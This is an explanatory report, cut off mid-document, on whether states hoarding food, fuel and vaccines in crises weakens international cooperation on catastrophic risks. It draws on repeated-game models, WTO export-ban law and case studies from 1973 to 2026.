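# Whether resource scarcity and crisis defection undermine international cooperation on catastrophic risks

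## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

In March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, China told its leading refiners to stop exporting diesel and gasoline, and several other countries in the region restricted exports too, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and Climate*. States often keep scarce goods such as fuel, food, medicines and industrial materials for themselves in an emergency.

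Some people who study dangers to humanity as a whole worry that this habit does harm beyond the shortages themselves. Countries that go without may come to distrust those that kept the supplies, and may then be less willing to work with them on other problems, including nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. If that is right, a fuel shortage could raise the chance of a disaster unrelated to fuel.

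### The terms

A *catastrophic risk* is a danger that could kill a large share of humanity or cause a lasting collapse of society. Researchers often set the threshold at 10 per cent of the world's population. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) use that figure in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, but acknowledge that it is arbitrary and that other researchers prefer 25 per cent. They compare it with COVID-19, which killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, or around 0.1 per cent of humanity, so a catastrophe would be at least a hundred times worse. No recent shortage of fuel or vaccines comes near that threshold, so the question is whether the way countries behave in small emergencies changes the odds of very large ones.

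*Hoarding* means a state keeping or buying up scarce goods beyond its immediate need, so that others get less. The most common form is the *export restriction*, which is a ban, quota, tax or licence rule that reduces what leaves a country. Immediate need is hard to judge from outside. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that China held 104 days' worth of crude oil, but about a third of China's oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz, beside Iran, and in March nobody knew how long the war would last. S&P Global reported that China fully lifted its export restrictions in July. A refiner in Shandong and a diesel importer in Manila could disagree in good faith about whether the ban was hoarding.

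*Crisis defection* means breaking or suspending a cooperative commitment because an emergency has raised the gain from doing so. Much hoarding breaks no commitment, since a state may never have promised its fuel to anyone. The Chinese case is borderline. A week before the outright ban, Beijing urged refiners to try to cancel shipments they had already agreed to, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Canceling them would have broken commercial contracts rather than treaty obligations, but a buyer who loses a contracted cargo has a clearer complaint than one who had only hoped to buy.

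An *issue area* is a subject on which states cooperate, such as trade, health, arms control or AI. *Spillover* is a change in cooperation in one issue area caused by events in another. For example, spillover occurs if a country responds to a ban on fuel exports by no longer sharing virus samples. Withholding its own coal would not count, because the dispute would still be about energy trade.

### Four premises

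With those terms in place, the worry comes apart into four claims:

1. Shortage makes states hoard.
2. Hoarding damages the trust of the states that go without, or their relations with the hoarder.
3. The damage spreads to other issue areas.
4. It reaches the issue areas on which catastrophic risk depends, and there it is large and lasting enough to matter.

The worry holds only if all four claims are true. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. A much lower figure would not be enough to dismiss the worry, because the stakes are so large. Ten per cent of humanity is roughly 800 million people, so an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of losing them amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. But this arithmetic can make almost anything look alarming, so the size of the effect at the last step has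 to be estimated from evidence rather than inferred from the size of the disaster.

It is easy to find export bans during shortages, but harder to show that the shortages caused them. Good evidence of causation would be restrictions that cluster when supplies tighten and lapse when supplies recover, in countries with no earlier plan to restrict. Evidence against it would be a severe shortage during which most suppliers kept exporting, or a finding that the same few governments restrict exports in good years and bad. Announcements should be counted separately from restrictions that took effect. In early October 2026, the United States, Russia and China had all floated bans or suspensions of diesel exports (Rao, 2026, *EU faces diesel shortage as major refiners ban exports*), but the American ban never came into force.

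**Hoarding and trust.** At a finance summit in Paris in June 2023, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, said that Western nations had bought up the world's COVID-19 vaccines "and were hogging them", and that Africans resented it, according to VOA Africa's *Ramaphosa*. The worst of the vaccine shortage had long passed, which suggests that such resentment can last. It is less clear how much of the resentment came from hoarding, because Ramaphosa also complained of the "enormous resistance" African states had met at the World Trade Organization when they wanted to make vaccines themselves. The University of Washington's *Global North's Pandemic Selfishness* adds a third grievance, that rich countries promised support through COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, and then fell short.

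To isolate the effect of hoarding on trust, a researcher would want to measure trust before and after a shortage, both in countries that went without supplies and in similar countries that received them. If trust fell equally in both groups, or had been low all along, the premise would be doubtful.

**Spread to other issue areas.** Ramaphosa was speaking at a meeting about development finance, and he also raised the unpaid promise of $100 billion a year in climate money. Mark Suzman, chief executive of the Gates Foundation, made a similar connection that October. He told the news site Devex that distrust left over from the pandemic had shaped arguments about the fairness of the global financial system at the annual meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (*Gates Foundation CEO urges action to repair global north-south schism*).

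So the grievance does carry over into later dealings, at least in speeches. But a president can complain about past treatment and still sign the agreement, and neither episode shows a government rejecting a deal it would otherwise have accepted. Refused deals, late ratifications, withheld data or changed votes would be much better evidence, provided they came from the states that had gone without. The premise would fail if those states kept making and honoring agreements with the hoarders at the usual rate.

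How much vaccine hoarding harms cooperation on catastrophic risks depends heavily on which states it hurt. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey first published in 2019, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) mapped the agreements that cover each major danger and found a patchwork, with no central body that could coordinate responses. Nuclear risk is managed largely through agreements between pairs of states. A country that has no nuclear weapons and went without vaccines has little to withdraw from an agreement between the United States and Russia. Detecting dangerous asteroids depends mostly on scientists and space agencies. Pandemic control needs wider cooperation, because an outbreak can begin anywhere and any government can delay reporting it. If hoarding does harm cooperation on catastrophic risks, the harm should appear first in health.

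A patchwork of separate forums may also limit damage, since a quarrel in one need not stop work in another. But Rhodes and Kemp found that some dangers had almost no international rules, including AI systems with roughly human-level general ability. For those dangers, the harm would be that countries never make an agreement, which will not show up in any treaty record.

Stauffer and colleagues give this last premise some support. They name the erosion of the world's capacity for collective action as one of the main paths by which a hazard grows into a catastrophe. They base this judgement on a literature review, a survey with 254 usable responses and two rounds of consultation. It mostly concerns trust that the hazard itself destroys, as when a cyberattack sets governments against each other, rather than trust that states lost in an earlier shortage. Their historical example, the Cold War,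 is also awkward, because the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, in the middle of it. A lapse in inspections, outbreak reporting or negotiations would confirm the premise if it lasted for years and investigators could trace it to a past shortage. A lapse that ended once supplies returned would count against it.

### Eyal's version, and the objection that it proves too much

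Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University, made a closely related argument in *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2022. Longtermists give great weight to the far future, and they tend to rank climate change below engineered pathogens and AI because it is unlikely to kill everyone. Eyal (2022) replied that climate change could still raise the risk of extinction indirectly, by weakening the world's ability to deal with other dangers.

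Eyal had three mechanisms in mind. First, states under climate stress have less money and attention for preventing anything else. Second, angry parties cooperate badly, and he thought the war in Ukraine had set back progress on climate in this way. Third, a state may urgently need something, such as flood relief, that a stronger state cares little about. The needy state refuses to help with a goal they share until the stronger one deals with that need. The stronger state feels blackmailed, and work on the shared goal collapses. He thought something like this had recently brought down talks on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons.

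He does not write about hoarding, but it fits the third mechanism well. A country without vaccines or diesel needs them urgently, while the country holding the stock can wait. The first mechanism involves no hoarding. A government dealing with a flood, with its officials exhausted, would drop out of arms talks even if its neighbours had shared everything they had. Anyone who finds that cooperation weakened after a shortage therefore still has to work out whether resentment or overload was the cause.

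A commenter on the forum objected that the reasoning was so general that almost any grievance would fit it. One could equally argue, the commenter wrote, that the lack of a communist revolution endangers humanity, because it leaves states burdened with the profit motive and so less able to coordinate on what matters. The commenter wanted specific evidence that climate change threatens extinction in itself.

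Eyal conceded that various issues might in theory interfere with cooperation. He argued that climate change was different because the disputes were already visible and very large sums were at stake, for instance in United Nations discussions of a global tax to pay for climate losses. He then described how anger and conditional demands could interfere with cooperation.

The reply partly answers the commenter's objection. The conditional-demands mechanism applies only where one side's need is urgent and the other side is comfortable, which rules out most grievances. But anger is as general as the commenter said. States always have grievances over something, such as tariffs, fishing grounds or old borders, and they still reach agreements with one another. Hoarding deserves special concern only if it does more damage than these ordinary quarrels, so any serious test needs to compare the two.

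Another commenter argued that the long-run effects of instability are so hard to predict that people worried about extinction should work directly on pathogens and AI. Eyal largely agreed, and said they might disagree only about how small a share of resources climate work should get. Someone can therefore accept the worry and still think money is better spent on other things.

### Two claims that are easy to mistake for this one

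Scarcity could undermine cooperation without any fighting, if an inspection lapses or a negotiation goes nowhere. This worry is different from the fear that scarcity will cause war, which people often think of first. Eyal's post also contains the argument about war, in which heat and water shortage in South Asia could lead nuclear-armed neighbours to fight over water or over the migration and unrest that follow. A long history of rivals sharing rivers peacefully would be reassuring about water wars but would do little to ease the worry about cooperation.

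The other claim is that hoarding is bad in itself, because it is wasteful or unjust. *A global sharing mechanism of resources* (2022) supports the charge of waste with a simplified model of two communities, each facing an epidemic with limited protective equipment. Trade barriers made the epidemic worse, but when the communities shared equipment and did enough to slow infection between them, neither ever ran out. This harm occurs within a single emergency, through the spread of disease and the flow of supplies, and does not depend on resentment between the communities. An article in Foreign Affairs (2021) made the argument about injustice. It described rich countries buying up vast vaccine supplies while poorer ones faced extreme scarcity, and quoted the South African government's warning of "vaccine apartheid".

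Both charges could be true without the wider worry holding, if the states that went without are forgiving or have nothing to withhold. The worry could also hold even if the charges are false. A government that bans grain exports to feed its own hungry citizens may be doing nothing wrong, but its former customers may still resent it for a decade.

### The rival hypothesis

Crises might instead bring states together. After a shared shock, governments can see the harm of having no rules, and leaders can take steps that voters would have rejected a year earlier. On this hypothesis, a bad shortage leads states to set up common stockpiles, warning systems or treaties that outlast it and leave the world better prepared for the larger dangers.

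In *Derailment risk*, Laybourn, Evans and Dyke (2023) consider how environmental damage could either hinder or encourage climate action. They warn that it may deter global cooperation, and they describe limits on food exports as hoarding. They also note that disasters can act as "focusing events", which make policymakers notice a threat and spur activists to press for change. Their diagram has a question mark on the link between environmental shocks and political support for action, because they could not find enough research to say which effect is stronger. SCRI's *derailment risk*, from a project that the Strategic Climate Risks Initiative led in 2024 and 2025, also considers both the hope that climate impacts will reinforce action and the fear that they will distract from it. Both works are about climate impacts weakening climate action, so they say little about whether these effects would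 spread to arms control or AI.

The diesel shortage of October 2026 can be read as evidence for either side. Rao reported that the Trump administration had demanded that European countries release their own diesel stocks or lose access to American supplies. On 2 October President Trump ruled out an export ban and said it had never been under serious consideration, as the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to release 100 million barrels from stockpiles (Prior, 2026, *Trump Drops Diesel Export Ban Threat As G7 Nations Agree To Release*). Believers in the rival hypothesis will see a shortage that produced joint action within days, while sceptics will object that a one-off release of oil is not an institution and that the allies acted under a threat they may remember.

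Both could be right, since a state may join a new stockpiling scheme and still resent the neighbour that made it necessary. A crisis might also strengthen cooperation on the issue it affected while weakening cooperation on others. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers would have to follow the same states for some years after a shortage and count the agreements they made and kept, both on the affected issue and on others.

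## Why do states hoard when supplies run short?

A government can value good relations with its neighbours and still have reason to block exports. A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why. Suppose one state exports grain and another exports diesel, and each decides every year whether to allow exports. If both allow them, each gets 3 points of national benefit that year, and if both block them, each gets 1. If only one blocks them, it keeps its own goods and can still buy its neighbour's, so it gets 5 points and the neighbour gets none.

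### The game, year by year

If the two states dealt with each other only once, each would do better by closing whatever the other did. A state that closes gets 5 instead of 3 if the other stays open, and 1 instead of 0 if the other closes. Both would therefore close and get 1, although both could have had 3 by staying open. But states meet again next year, so each can follow strict reciprocity, staying open until the other closes and then closing for good.

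Under that rule, a state that closes gains 5 − 3 = 2 this year and loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later year. The weight of those later losses depends on the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a state values next year's gains relative to this year's. Next year's loss counts as 2δ, the following year's as 2δ², and so on, for a total of 2δ/(1 − δ). States stay open if the one-off gain from closing is no larger than that total. With a gain of 2, δ has to be at least 0.5.

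An unexpected one-year shortage makes goods kept at home worth much more, so closing alone yields 9 instead of 5. The gain from closing rises to 6 while the later losses stay the same, so δ has to be at least 0.75.

| | Normal year | Shortage year |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay open | 3 each | 3 each |
| Closing alone | 5 | 9 |
| Both close | 1 each | 1 each |
| One-off gain from closing alone | 2 | 6 |
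| Lowest δ at which openness holds | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Suppose δ is 0.7 for both states. The future losses from closing are then about 4.67, which outweighs the gain of 2 from closing in a normal year but not the gain of 6 in a bad one. The arrangement can therefore last twenty normal years and fail in the first bad one, even though neither government has become less patient or honest. The partner learns from the ban that δ is below 0.75, but not that the state would cheat in a normal year.

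Harsher retaliation would not prevent hoarding in the shortage. At δ = 0.7, the threat of two years of closure is enough to keep exports open in a normal year, because a state would lose 1.4 + 0.98 = 2.38 from the closure, more than it would gain by hoarding. In the shortage, the gain from hoarding exceeds even the 4.67 a state would lose from permanent closure.

Leaders may also be less patient than their countries. A president with a δ of 0.95 and a 75 per cent chance of staying in office each year will act as if δ were about 0.71, which is high enough to sustain cooperation in normal years but not during the shortage.

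The result depends on the shortage being a surprise. If both states expect a 30 per cent chance of a shortage each year, and expect it to end the arrangement, they have less future cooperation to lose. At δ = 0.7, the future loss from closing falls from 4.67 to about 1.92, and the states do not stay open even in normal years. States that expect frequent crises could therefore stop cooperating before one occurs.

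So far each state has had only two choices. *A Theory of Managed Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger 1988, published in the American Economic Review in 1990) lets states restrict trade by degrees. In its model, two countries trade one good, and the amount each produces varies at random from year to year. Each government sees the year's output and then sets a tax or a quota on trade. A country that taxes trade can shift the price in its own favour, and it gains more by doing so when more goods cross the border, so the temptation to break their trade arrangement grows with the volume of trade. The threat of retaliation keeps trade free as long as the volume stays below a threshold. Above it, both countries raise their taxes just enough to remove the temptation.

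The same thing can happen in the numerical game. Suppose both states trim their exports during the shortage, so that each gets 2.5 instead of 3, and full closure yields 7 rather than 9 because there is less trade left to exploit. The gain from closing falls to 4.5, just under 4.67, so the arrangement survives. Each state gives up half a point for one year, and in return neither loses 2 points a year from then on. It would therefore be a mistake to count every export restriction as a collapse of cooperation, since the restriction in this case preserves it.

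It also matters whether states restrict trade with taxes or quotas. Bagwell and Staiger found that with taxes, protection rises gradually past the threshold. With quotas, the country with the tighter quota captures all the extra profit from scarcity, so the temptation to tighten is stronger, and the quota both countries will accept drops suddenly at the threshold.

Their model fits some shortages better than others. It assumes that world output is fixed, so it excludes global shortages. It fits a failed harvest in an importing country well, because that raises the volume of trade. A failed harvest in an exporting country lowers the volume and so should weaken the temptation, yet that is when an exporter seems most likely to keep its grain. In that case, the government is concerned with its own consumers rather than the terms on which it sells abroad.

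### How one ban leads to another

With many exporters, a ban also changes what the others face. Economists measure how buyers respond to price with the *elasticity* of demand. For food and fuel it tends to be low, because people cannot easily do without them. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 10 per cent rise in price cuts purchases by only 2 per cent. To find the price rise that matches a given shortfall, divide the shortfall by the elasticity: if 5 per cent of the supply disappears, the price rises by about 5/0.2 = 25 per cent. If an exporter that supplies another 5 per cent of the market then closes, the shortfall is 10 per cent and the price is about 50 per cent above where it began. (This is a rule of thumb for small changes. If the elasticity stays at exactly 0.2 throughout, the rises are 29 and 69 per cent.)

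Suppose three exporters each supply 5 per cent of the market, and their governments will tolerate price rises of 20, 40 and 70 per cent before banning exports. A shortfall, caused by weather or something else, raises the price by 25 per cent, so the first government bans exports. That takes the rise to 50 per cent. Half of it comes from the original shortfall and half from the ban, but the second government sees only the higher price and bans exports too. The rise reaches 75 per cent, the third government follows, and the price ends up at double its starting level. If the first government had kept exporting, the other two would have done the same and the rise would have stopped at 25 per cent. Releasing stocks lowers the price, so a large enough early release can stop the chain before the second ban.

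Giordani, Rocha and Ruta model this mechanism in *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Trade Policy* (2016). They assume that people get used to a certain food price and feel any rise above it as a loss. When the world price goes above that level, an exporting government taxes exports by the difference, which keeps the domestic price where it was. One small country's tax doesn't move the world price, but when all the exporting countries do this at once, less food reaches the world market, the price climbs further and every government has to raise its tax again.

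Suppose consumers are used to paying $300 a tonne and a bad harvest lifts the world price to $330. Exporting countries impose an export tax of $30 to keep their domestic price at $300. If half of any tax passes through to the world price, that price rises to $345. Exporters then raise the tax to $45, which pushes the world price to $352.50, and so on until the tax settles at $60 and the world price at $360. The final tax is twice the first one. In general, the final tax is the first tax multiplied by 1/(1 − η), where η is the share of the tax that passes through.

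Importers also push up the world price. They cut tariffs or subsidise purchases to protect their own consumers, which raises demand when supply is already short. Giordani and colleagues found that the multiplier becomes infinite in the extreme case where every exporter and importer shields its consumers completely. Some people have to eat less when there is less food, but if no government lets domestic prices rise, consumers have no price incentive to cut back, and no world price can bring demand into line with supply.

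One study tested whether governments change their trade policies in response to each other, using monthly records of trade measures in 77 countries from 2008 to 2011. The larger the share of world trade in a product that export restrictions and cuts to import barriers covered, the more likely a government was to adopt such measures itself. The measures also raised the prices of staple foods. The effect of other countries' measures remained after the analysis accounted for how far prices had moved from their usual level, which matters because governments facing the same price shock tend to act together even when they aren't reacting to each other. This is reasonable support for the mechanism in food during a period of very high prices, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism works as strongly in medicines or fuel.

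If the multiplier is real, the original shortage may explain only the first few bans. Governments that impose later bans are partly protecting themselves from the effects of the earlier ones.

### Blame at home

Voters' losses weigh heavily with a government because poor households spend so much of their income on food. The poorest tenth of households spend about 70 per cent of their income on it in Nigeria, 75 per cent in Vietnam and 50 per cent in Indonesia, according to figures that Giordani and colleagues cite. For these families, a doubling of the price of rice is an emergency. A minister who allowed rice exports just before the price rose will have to answer to voters, but not to the foreigners who go hungry because of an export ban, since they have no vote.

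This fear of blame can explain why a shortage raises the reward for closing from 5 to 9 in the game. The extra 4 points can represent the riots, strikes or lost elections that the government expects to avoid. A state might then close its exports even though it would earn more by selling.

An export ban hurts domestic farmers and refiners, who lose the high foreign price. In ordinary years, organised producers often get the trade policies they want. The loss-aversion model predicts that when prices rise far enough above what consumers are used to, the government will let producers take the loss instead. A country could help its poor more efficiently by letting exports continue and giving families cash, but many poorer governments may lack the means to do that quickly.

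Political scientists call it *involuntary defection* when a leader who wants to keep an agreement breaks it under domestic pressure. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, take the term from Robert Putnam. The partner has a reason to forgive this kind of breach, since the leader may well comply again once the pressure eases. But if only the government knows how much pressure it is under, it can exaggerate, and a partner with no way to check may not believe even honest governments.

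Acting on that pressure has drawbacks even for the countries that do so. The World Bank's *Why open markets matter for global food system resilience* (2026) concluded that restrictions meant to protect consumers in 2022 and 2023 made world prices more volatile and often failed to stabilise prices at home. A leader who knows this may still impose a ban, because holding back alone would not stop other countries from imposing theirs.

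### Scarcity in the laboratory and the field

Scarcity may also make people more willing to harm others even when they gain nothing by it. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, tested this with 120 livestock herders in southern Namibia. Half lived on land that produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare, and half on land that produced less than 100. The herders shared a language, a religion and a way of life, and the difference in grazing came from the soil, so it was unlikely that spiteful people had caused the scarcity or moved towards it.

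For *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior* (2014), researchers had people from a poor area and a better one play a *joy-of-destruction game*. Two people from the same small settlement, paired at random and in secret, each receive 10 Namibian dollars, and either can pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of the other's. Nobody learns who did what and the game does not repeat, so a player interested only in money would never pay. In the poor area 40 per cent paid, compared with 23.3 per cent in the better one. These are small numbers, 24 people against 14, and the simple comparison is statistically significant at the usual level only if one assumes in advance that scarcity can make people more destructive but not less. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for herd size, friendships within the group and other influences.

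Much of the destruction seems to have come from fear. Among herders who expected to lose money to their partner, 93 per cent in the poor area and 69 per cent in the better area destroyed the partner's money. Among those who expected no harm, the figures were 22 and 7 per cent. The researchers did not pay players for accurate predictions, so some may have claimed to fear an attack to excuse their own.

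The herders also played a *public goods game*, in which a group of three does best if everyone pays into a common fund, but each member does best by keeping the money. This game is a much closer match to cooperation between states, and scarcity made no clear difference to contributions. People in the poor area gave an average of 4.73 dollars out of 10, and those in the better area gave 4.45. Earlier experiments had mixed results. In some, people took less from a shared resource when it was scarce, but in another, Colombian water users became less cooperative after severe shortages. Those sudden shortages resemble an export crisis more than the Namibian herders' lifelong scarcity does.

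Other experiments also support the importance of fear. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews a game in which players build up earnings and can pay to disable their partner, which destroys the partner's money and prevents retaliation. Nobody used this option when only one player had it, but the destruction rate rose to 77.8 per cent when both did, with most of the destruction in the first round. Pairs that got through the first round unharmed were much less destructive afterwards. In a simpler version, about half the players struck first when both could strike, compared with 4 per cent when only one could. Most would-be attackers chose a defence when the experimenters offered one. Fear does not explain all of the destruction, however, because in two other studies between 11 and 16 per cent of participants destroyed a partner's money when they faced no threat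 themselves.

A reserve built up in good years might work for a state as the defence option did for these players, because a government with ample stocks has less reason to halt exports before its neighbours do. Building the same reserve during a shortage would give other states more reason to halt theirs.

Unlike these players, governments deal with the same partners for decades, act in public view, and usually gain something by banning exports. They also decide in groups, which has an uncertain effect. Jeon and Mago describe experiments with more than 10,000 people in which destruction rose from roughly 4 to 13 per cent when people decided as part of a group, apparently because nobody felt personally responsible. It fell markedly when others could observe the choice or the group had to justify it in discussion. A cabinet that debates a ban and then announces it is more like these accountable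 groups, but an official acting on vague instructions may not be. The experiments make it more believable that governments ban exports pre-emptively, but they don't show how often this happens.

### What trade law allows

Most trading nations have promised not to ban exports, with large exceptions. The promise is in Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947 and is now part of World Trade Organization law. The article prohibits quotas, bans and restrictive licences on exports as well as imports. It does not cover "duties, taxes or other charges", so a government can discourage exports with a steep tax without breaking it.

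Informal government requests can count as export restrictions. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled against Japan, whose trade ministry had pressed companies to stop exporting semiconductors below cost. Japan argued that its requests had no legal force, but the panel found that they worked in the same way as mandatory rules, according to the WTO's *Article XI General Elimination of Quantitative Restrictions*. By that reasoning, privately asking refiners to hold back diesel shipments could also be an export restriction.

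The main exception for shortages, Article XI:2(a), permits export bans "temporarily applied to prevent or relieve critical shortages" of food or other essential products. In 2012 the WTO Appellate Body, then the organisation's highest tribunal, interpreted those words in a dispute over China's export quota on a type of bauxite. It held that a restriction must last for a limited time, although the government need not fix the end date in advance. A shortage is critical if it has reached a decisive stage or amounts to a crisis, and states may also act to prevent an imminent shortage. China's quota had been in place for at least a decade with no sign of ending. The panel that first heard the case had found that even if China's reserves would run out in 16 years, as China maintained, this was not yet a crisis.

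Indonesia used the same defence for its restrictions on nickel ore exports, arguing that they were preventing a critical shortage of an essential product. In December 2022 a WTO panel found that the restrictions were illegal and that the exceptions did not cover them (Smbatyan, *WTO Panel Report on the Inadmissibility of Restrictions on Raw Materials Exports*). Both cases concerned long-running policies on raw materials. A four-month ban on wheat exports after a failed harvest would be much easier to defend, and would probably end before a panel could rule.

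Article XX(j) covers measures essential to acquiring or distributing "products in general or local short supply". It was meant to last three years, for the shortages that followed the Second World War, and was hardly used until India relied on it in a dispute over solar panels, according to the law firm White & Case. The clause is looser than Article XI:2(a) in that the shortage need not be critical. But it also entitles all members to an equitable share of the international supply, a condition that bears directly on hoarding. India lost the dispute because the tribunal, in deciding whether a product is in short supply, counted what a country can get from abroad as well as what it makes itself, according to Mondaq's *WTO Appellate Body Rules Against India's Domestic Content Requirements for Solar Products*. A state that could import what it needs would therefore struggle to use this clause.

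Article XXI is the widest exception. It lets a state take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", including in wartime or another emergency in international relations. The state's discretion has limits, although the words "which it considers" seem to leave the judgement to the state. *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2022) reports that in December 2022 panels ruled against American duties that the United States had defended on security grounds. A wartime fuel ban would have a stronger claim to the exception than a duty on an ally's steel.

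### Why agreements include a way out

Rosendorff and Milner argue that broad exceptions like these help agreements last. An *escape clause* lets a state suspend a promise for a while without leaving the agreement. In their model, two governments first negotiate the penalty for using the clause, then trade year after year without knowing how much domestic pressure they will face the next year. A government under heavy pressure can restrict trade, accept the penalty and go back to cooperating. Its partner doesn't retaliate, partly because it may need the clause itself one day.

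The penalty for closing exports has to be moderate. Suppose that in the two-state game δ stays at 0.7, but a state that closes faces a penalty instead of permanent retaliation. Closing gains the state 2 in a normal year, so it would close every year unless the penalty were above 2. In the shortage closing gains 6, and the state will want to close. Leaving the arrangement would lose it 4.67 in future trade, so it would accept a smaller penalty but leave at the first severe shortage if the penalty were larger. With a penalty between 2 and 4.67, the state keeps exports open in normal years, closes them in the shortage and reopens them afterwards.

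As evidence, Rosendorff and Milner compare two GATT clauses. Article XIX lets a country block a surge of imports, but under the older rules it had to compensate the exporters or face retaliation. Governments invoked it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping rules, which don't require compensation or allow retaliation, more than two thousand times from 1970 onwards. The two clauses apply to different situations, so this difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap is in the direction the model predicts.

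By this argument, the exception for export bans is too easy to use. Article XI:2(a) does not require governments to compensate the countries that lose their supplies. A government must show only that the shortage is critical and the ban temporary, and it seldom has to do so while the shortage lasts. The model would predict that states use the exception often, including in doubtful cases, but seldom abandon the agreement over a shortage, because staying in it requires so little of them.

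By contrast, Rosendorff and Milner point out that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the SALT agreements on nuclear arsenals and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no clause for temporary suspension, though some allowed a party to withdraw after giving notice. They suggest that leaders face fewer domestic shocks over arms control because voters and interest groups are less involved in it. If so, the lack of an escape clause does little harm in ordinary times. But a government under sudden pressure would have to comply fully or leave, because it could not suspend an inspection for six months.

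### When hoarding is a breach

Much of what people call hoarding breaks no trade rule. A government that taxes exports usually stays within GATT, and so does one that outbids poorer countries for vaccines, since buying is not an export restriction. Other cases fall under exceptions to the rules, and Japan's trade ministry, METI, holds that restrictions meeting the terms of those exceptions cannot be criticised as unfair. Only the remaining cases, such as a ban that outlasts the shortage or begins without one, clearly breach the rules and so clearly count as crisis defection.

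China's order to its refiners in March 2026 is hard to classify. Fuel is essential, and the restrictions proved temporary. The dispute would be over whether a critical shortage was imminent, since the war threatened supplies but China held large oil stocks.

The importing country's reaction may matter more than whether the export ban is legal. In the repeated game, a defection does damage because the partner responds to it, and a partner that accepts the exception has no reason to respond. But governments that have lost their supplies may well resent even a legal ban. They can also judge the exporter by how it carried out the ban. If it stopped exports when its own silos were nearly empty and resumed them after the harvest, its partners learn little new about it. They have better grounds for distrust if it had months of stock in hand, even if a panel would have upheld the ban.

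## What did states do in food and energy emergencies?

There have been at least five large international food or energy emergencies since 1973, and in each, some governments kept or diverted supplies that others needed. Usually only a minority of exporters restricted trade, but they included some of the largest.

| Emergency | Who restricted exports | Trade affected | How long | Prices | Joint response |
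|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, 1973–74 | Arab producers, as a political weapon | Over 7% of world oil supply | 5 to 9 months | Oil nearly quadrupled | International Energy Agency |
| Food, 2007–08 | 25 of 81 countries surveyed | Suppliers of about a third of rice exports | Months to 4 years | Thai rice nearly tripled | Shared market data, from 2011 |
| Food, 2022 | About 30 countries | 17% of traded calories at the peak | Weeks to years | Record high in March, back to pre-war level by autumn | Exemption for food aid |
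| European gas, 2022 | Russia, as a political weapon | About 45% of EU gas imports before the cuts | Still largely in place | Over ten times the usual level | Joint cut in demand |
| Fuel, fertiliser and food, 2026 | 13 to 18 countries by June | About a fifth of seaborne diesel lost in July, partly through war damage | Months, some continuing | Urea fertiliser doubled | Record release of oil stocks |

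### Food in 2007–08 and 2022

The 2008 rice shortage is the clearest case of a shortage that governments caused. World rice harvests were good, but the prices of other staples had been climbing since 2006, after drought in Australia, a rise in the oil price and heavy buying of maize for biofuel. India was short of wheat for its subsidised ration shops, so in October 2007 it restricted rice exports to keep more rice for them. Vietnam restricted its own exports in the following months. The Philippines, then the largest importer, bought heavily at rising prices because it feared the situation would get worse. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization surveyed 81 countries and found that 25 had banned exports or raised taxes on them, while 43 had cut taxes on food imports.

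The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated how much these policies added to world prices. They compared the rise in domestic prices with the rise in world prices to measure how far each government had shielded its own market, then calculated what the world price would have been without the shielding. The policies accounted for about 45 per cent of the rise in the price of rice between 2006 and 2008, and almost 30 per cent of the rise in the price of wheat. *Export restrictions don't solve scarcity; they redistribute it* (Heerman and Wessel, 2026) gives the same figures. These figures include the effect of tariff cuts that importers made to protect their consumers, so they overstate the effect of hoarding by exporters.

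Thailand, the largest rice exporter, kept selling throughout. Prices began to fall in May 2008, on news that Japan might sell the Philippines some of the stored rice it had imported under its trade commitments. Japan shipped hardly any of it, but the prospect seems to have persuaded other holders to sell. Vietnam allowed exports again within months, while India kept its export ban on ordinary rice until 2011. That year the G20 set up the Agricultural Market Information System, which pools data on harvests and stocks. As Heerman and Wessel explain, governments often ban exports because they fear a shortage but cannot tell how large it is, so better data should prevent some bans.

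The next big food emergency began in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and closed the ports through which Ukraine shipped most of its grain. According to the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), the export restrictions that followed covered about 17 per cent of traded calories at their peak in spring and around 7 per cent by mid-July. Individual bans varied widely in length. Indonesia, which supplies more than half of the world's palm oil exports, banned them on 28 April and lifted the ban on 23 May, as its storage tanks filled and its farmers protested. India banned wheat exports in May and still had the ban in place three years later, although it let through cargoes that buyers had already secured with letters of credit. Indonesia produces far more palm oil than it consumes and could not keep the surplus at home for long, whereas India eats nearly all of its own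 wheat.

The effect of the 2022 bans on prices is harder to estimate because the war had also removed grain from the market. Prices fell again over the summer, partly because a deal reopened some of Ukraine's ports.

In June 2022 the WTO's members agreed not to restrict exports of food that the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, buys for humanitarian use. They had failed to agree on the same exemption in December 2020, so the crisis probably helped. But the exemption does not protect commercial importers, whom governments can refuse with less embarrassment, and the agency buys only a few million tonnes a year, against a world cereal trade of nearly 500 million. The decision also preserved each government's right to protect its own food security.

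### The 1973 oil embargo and the rules that followed

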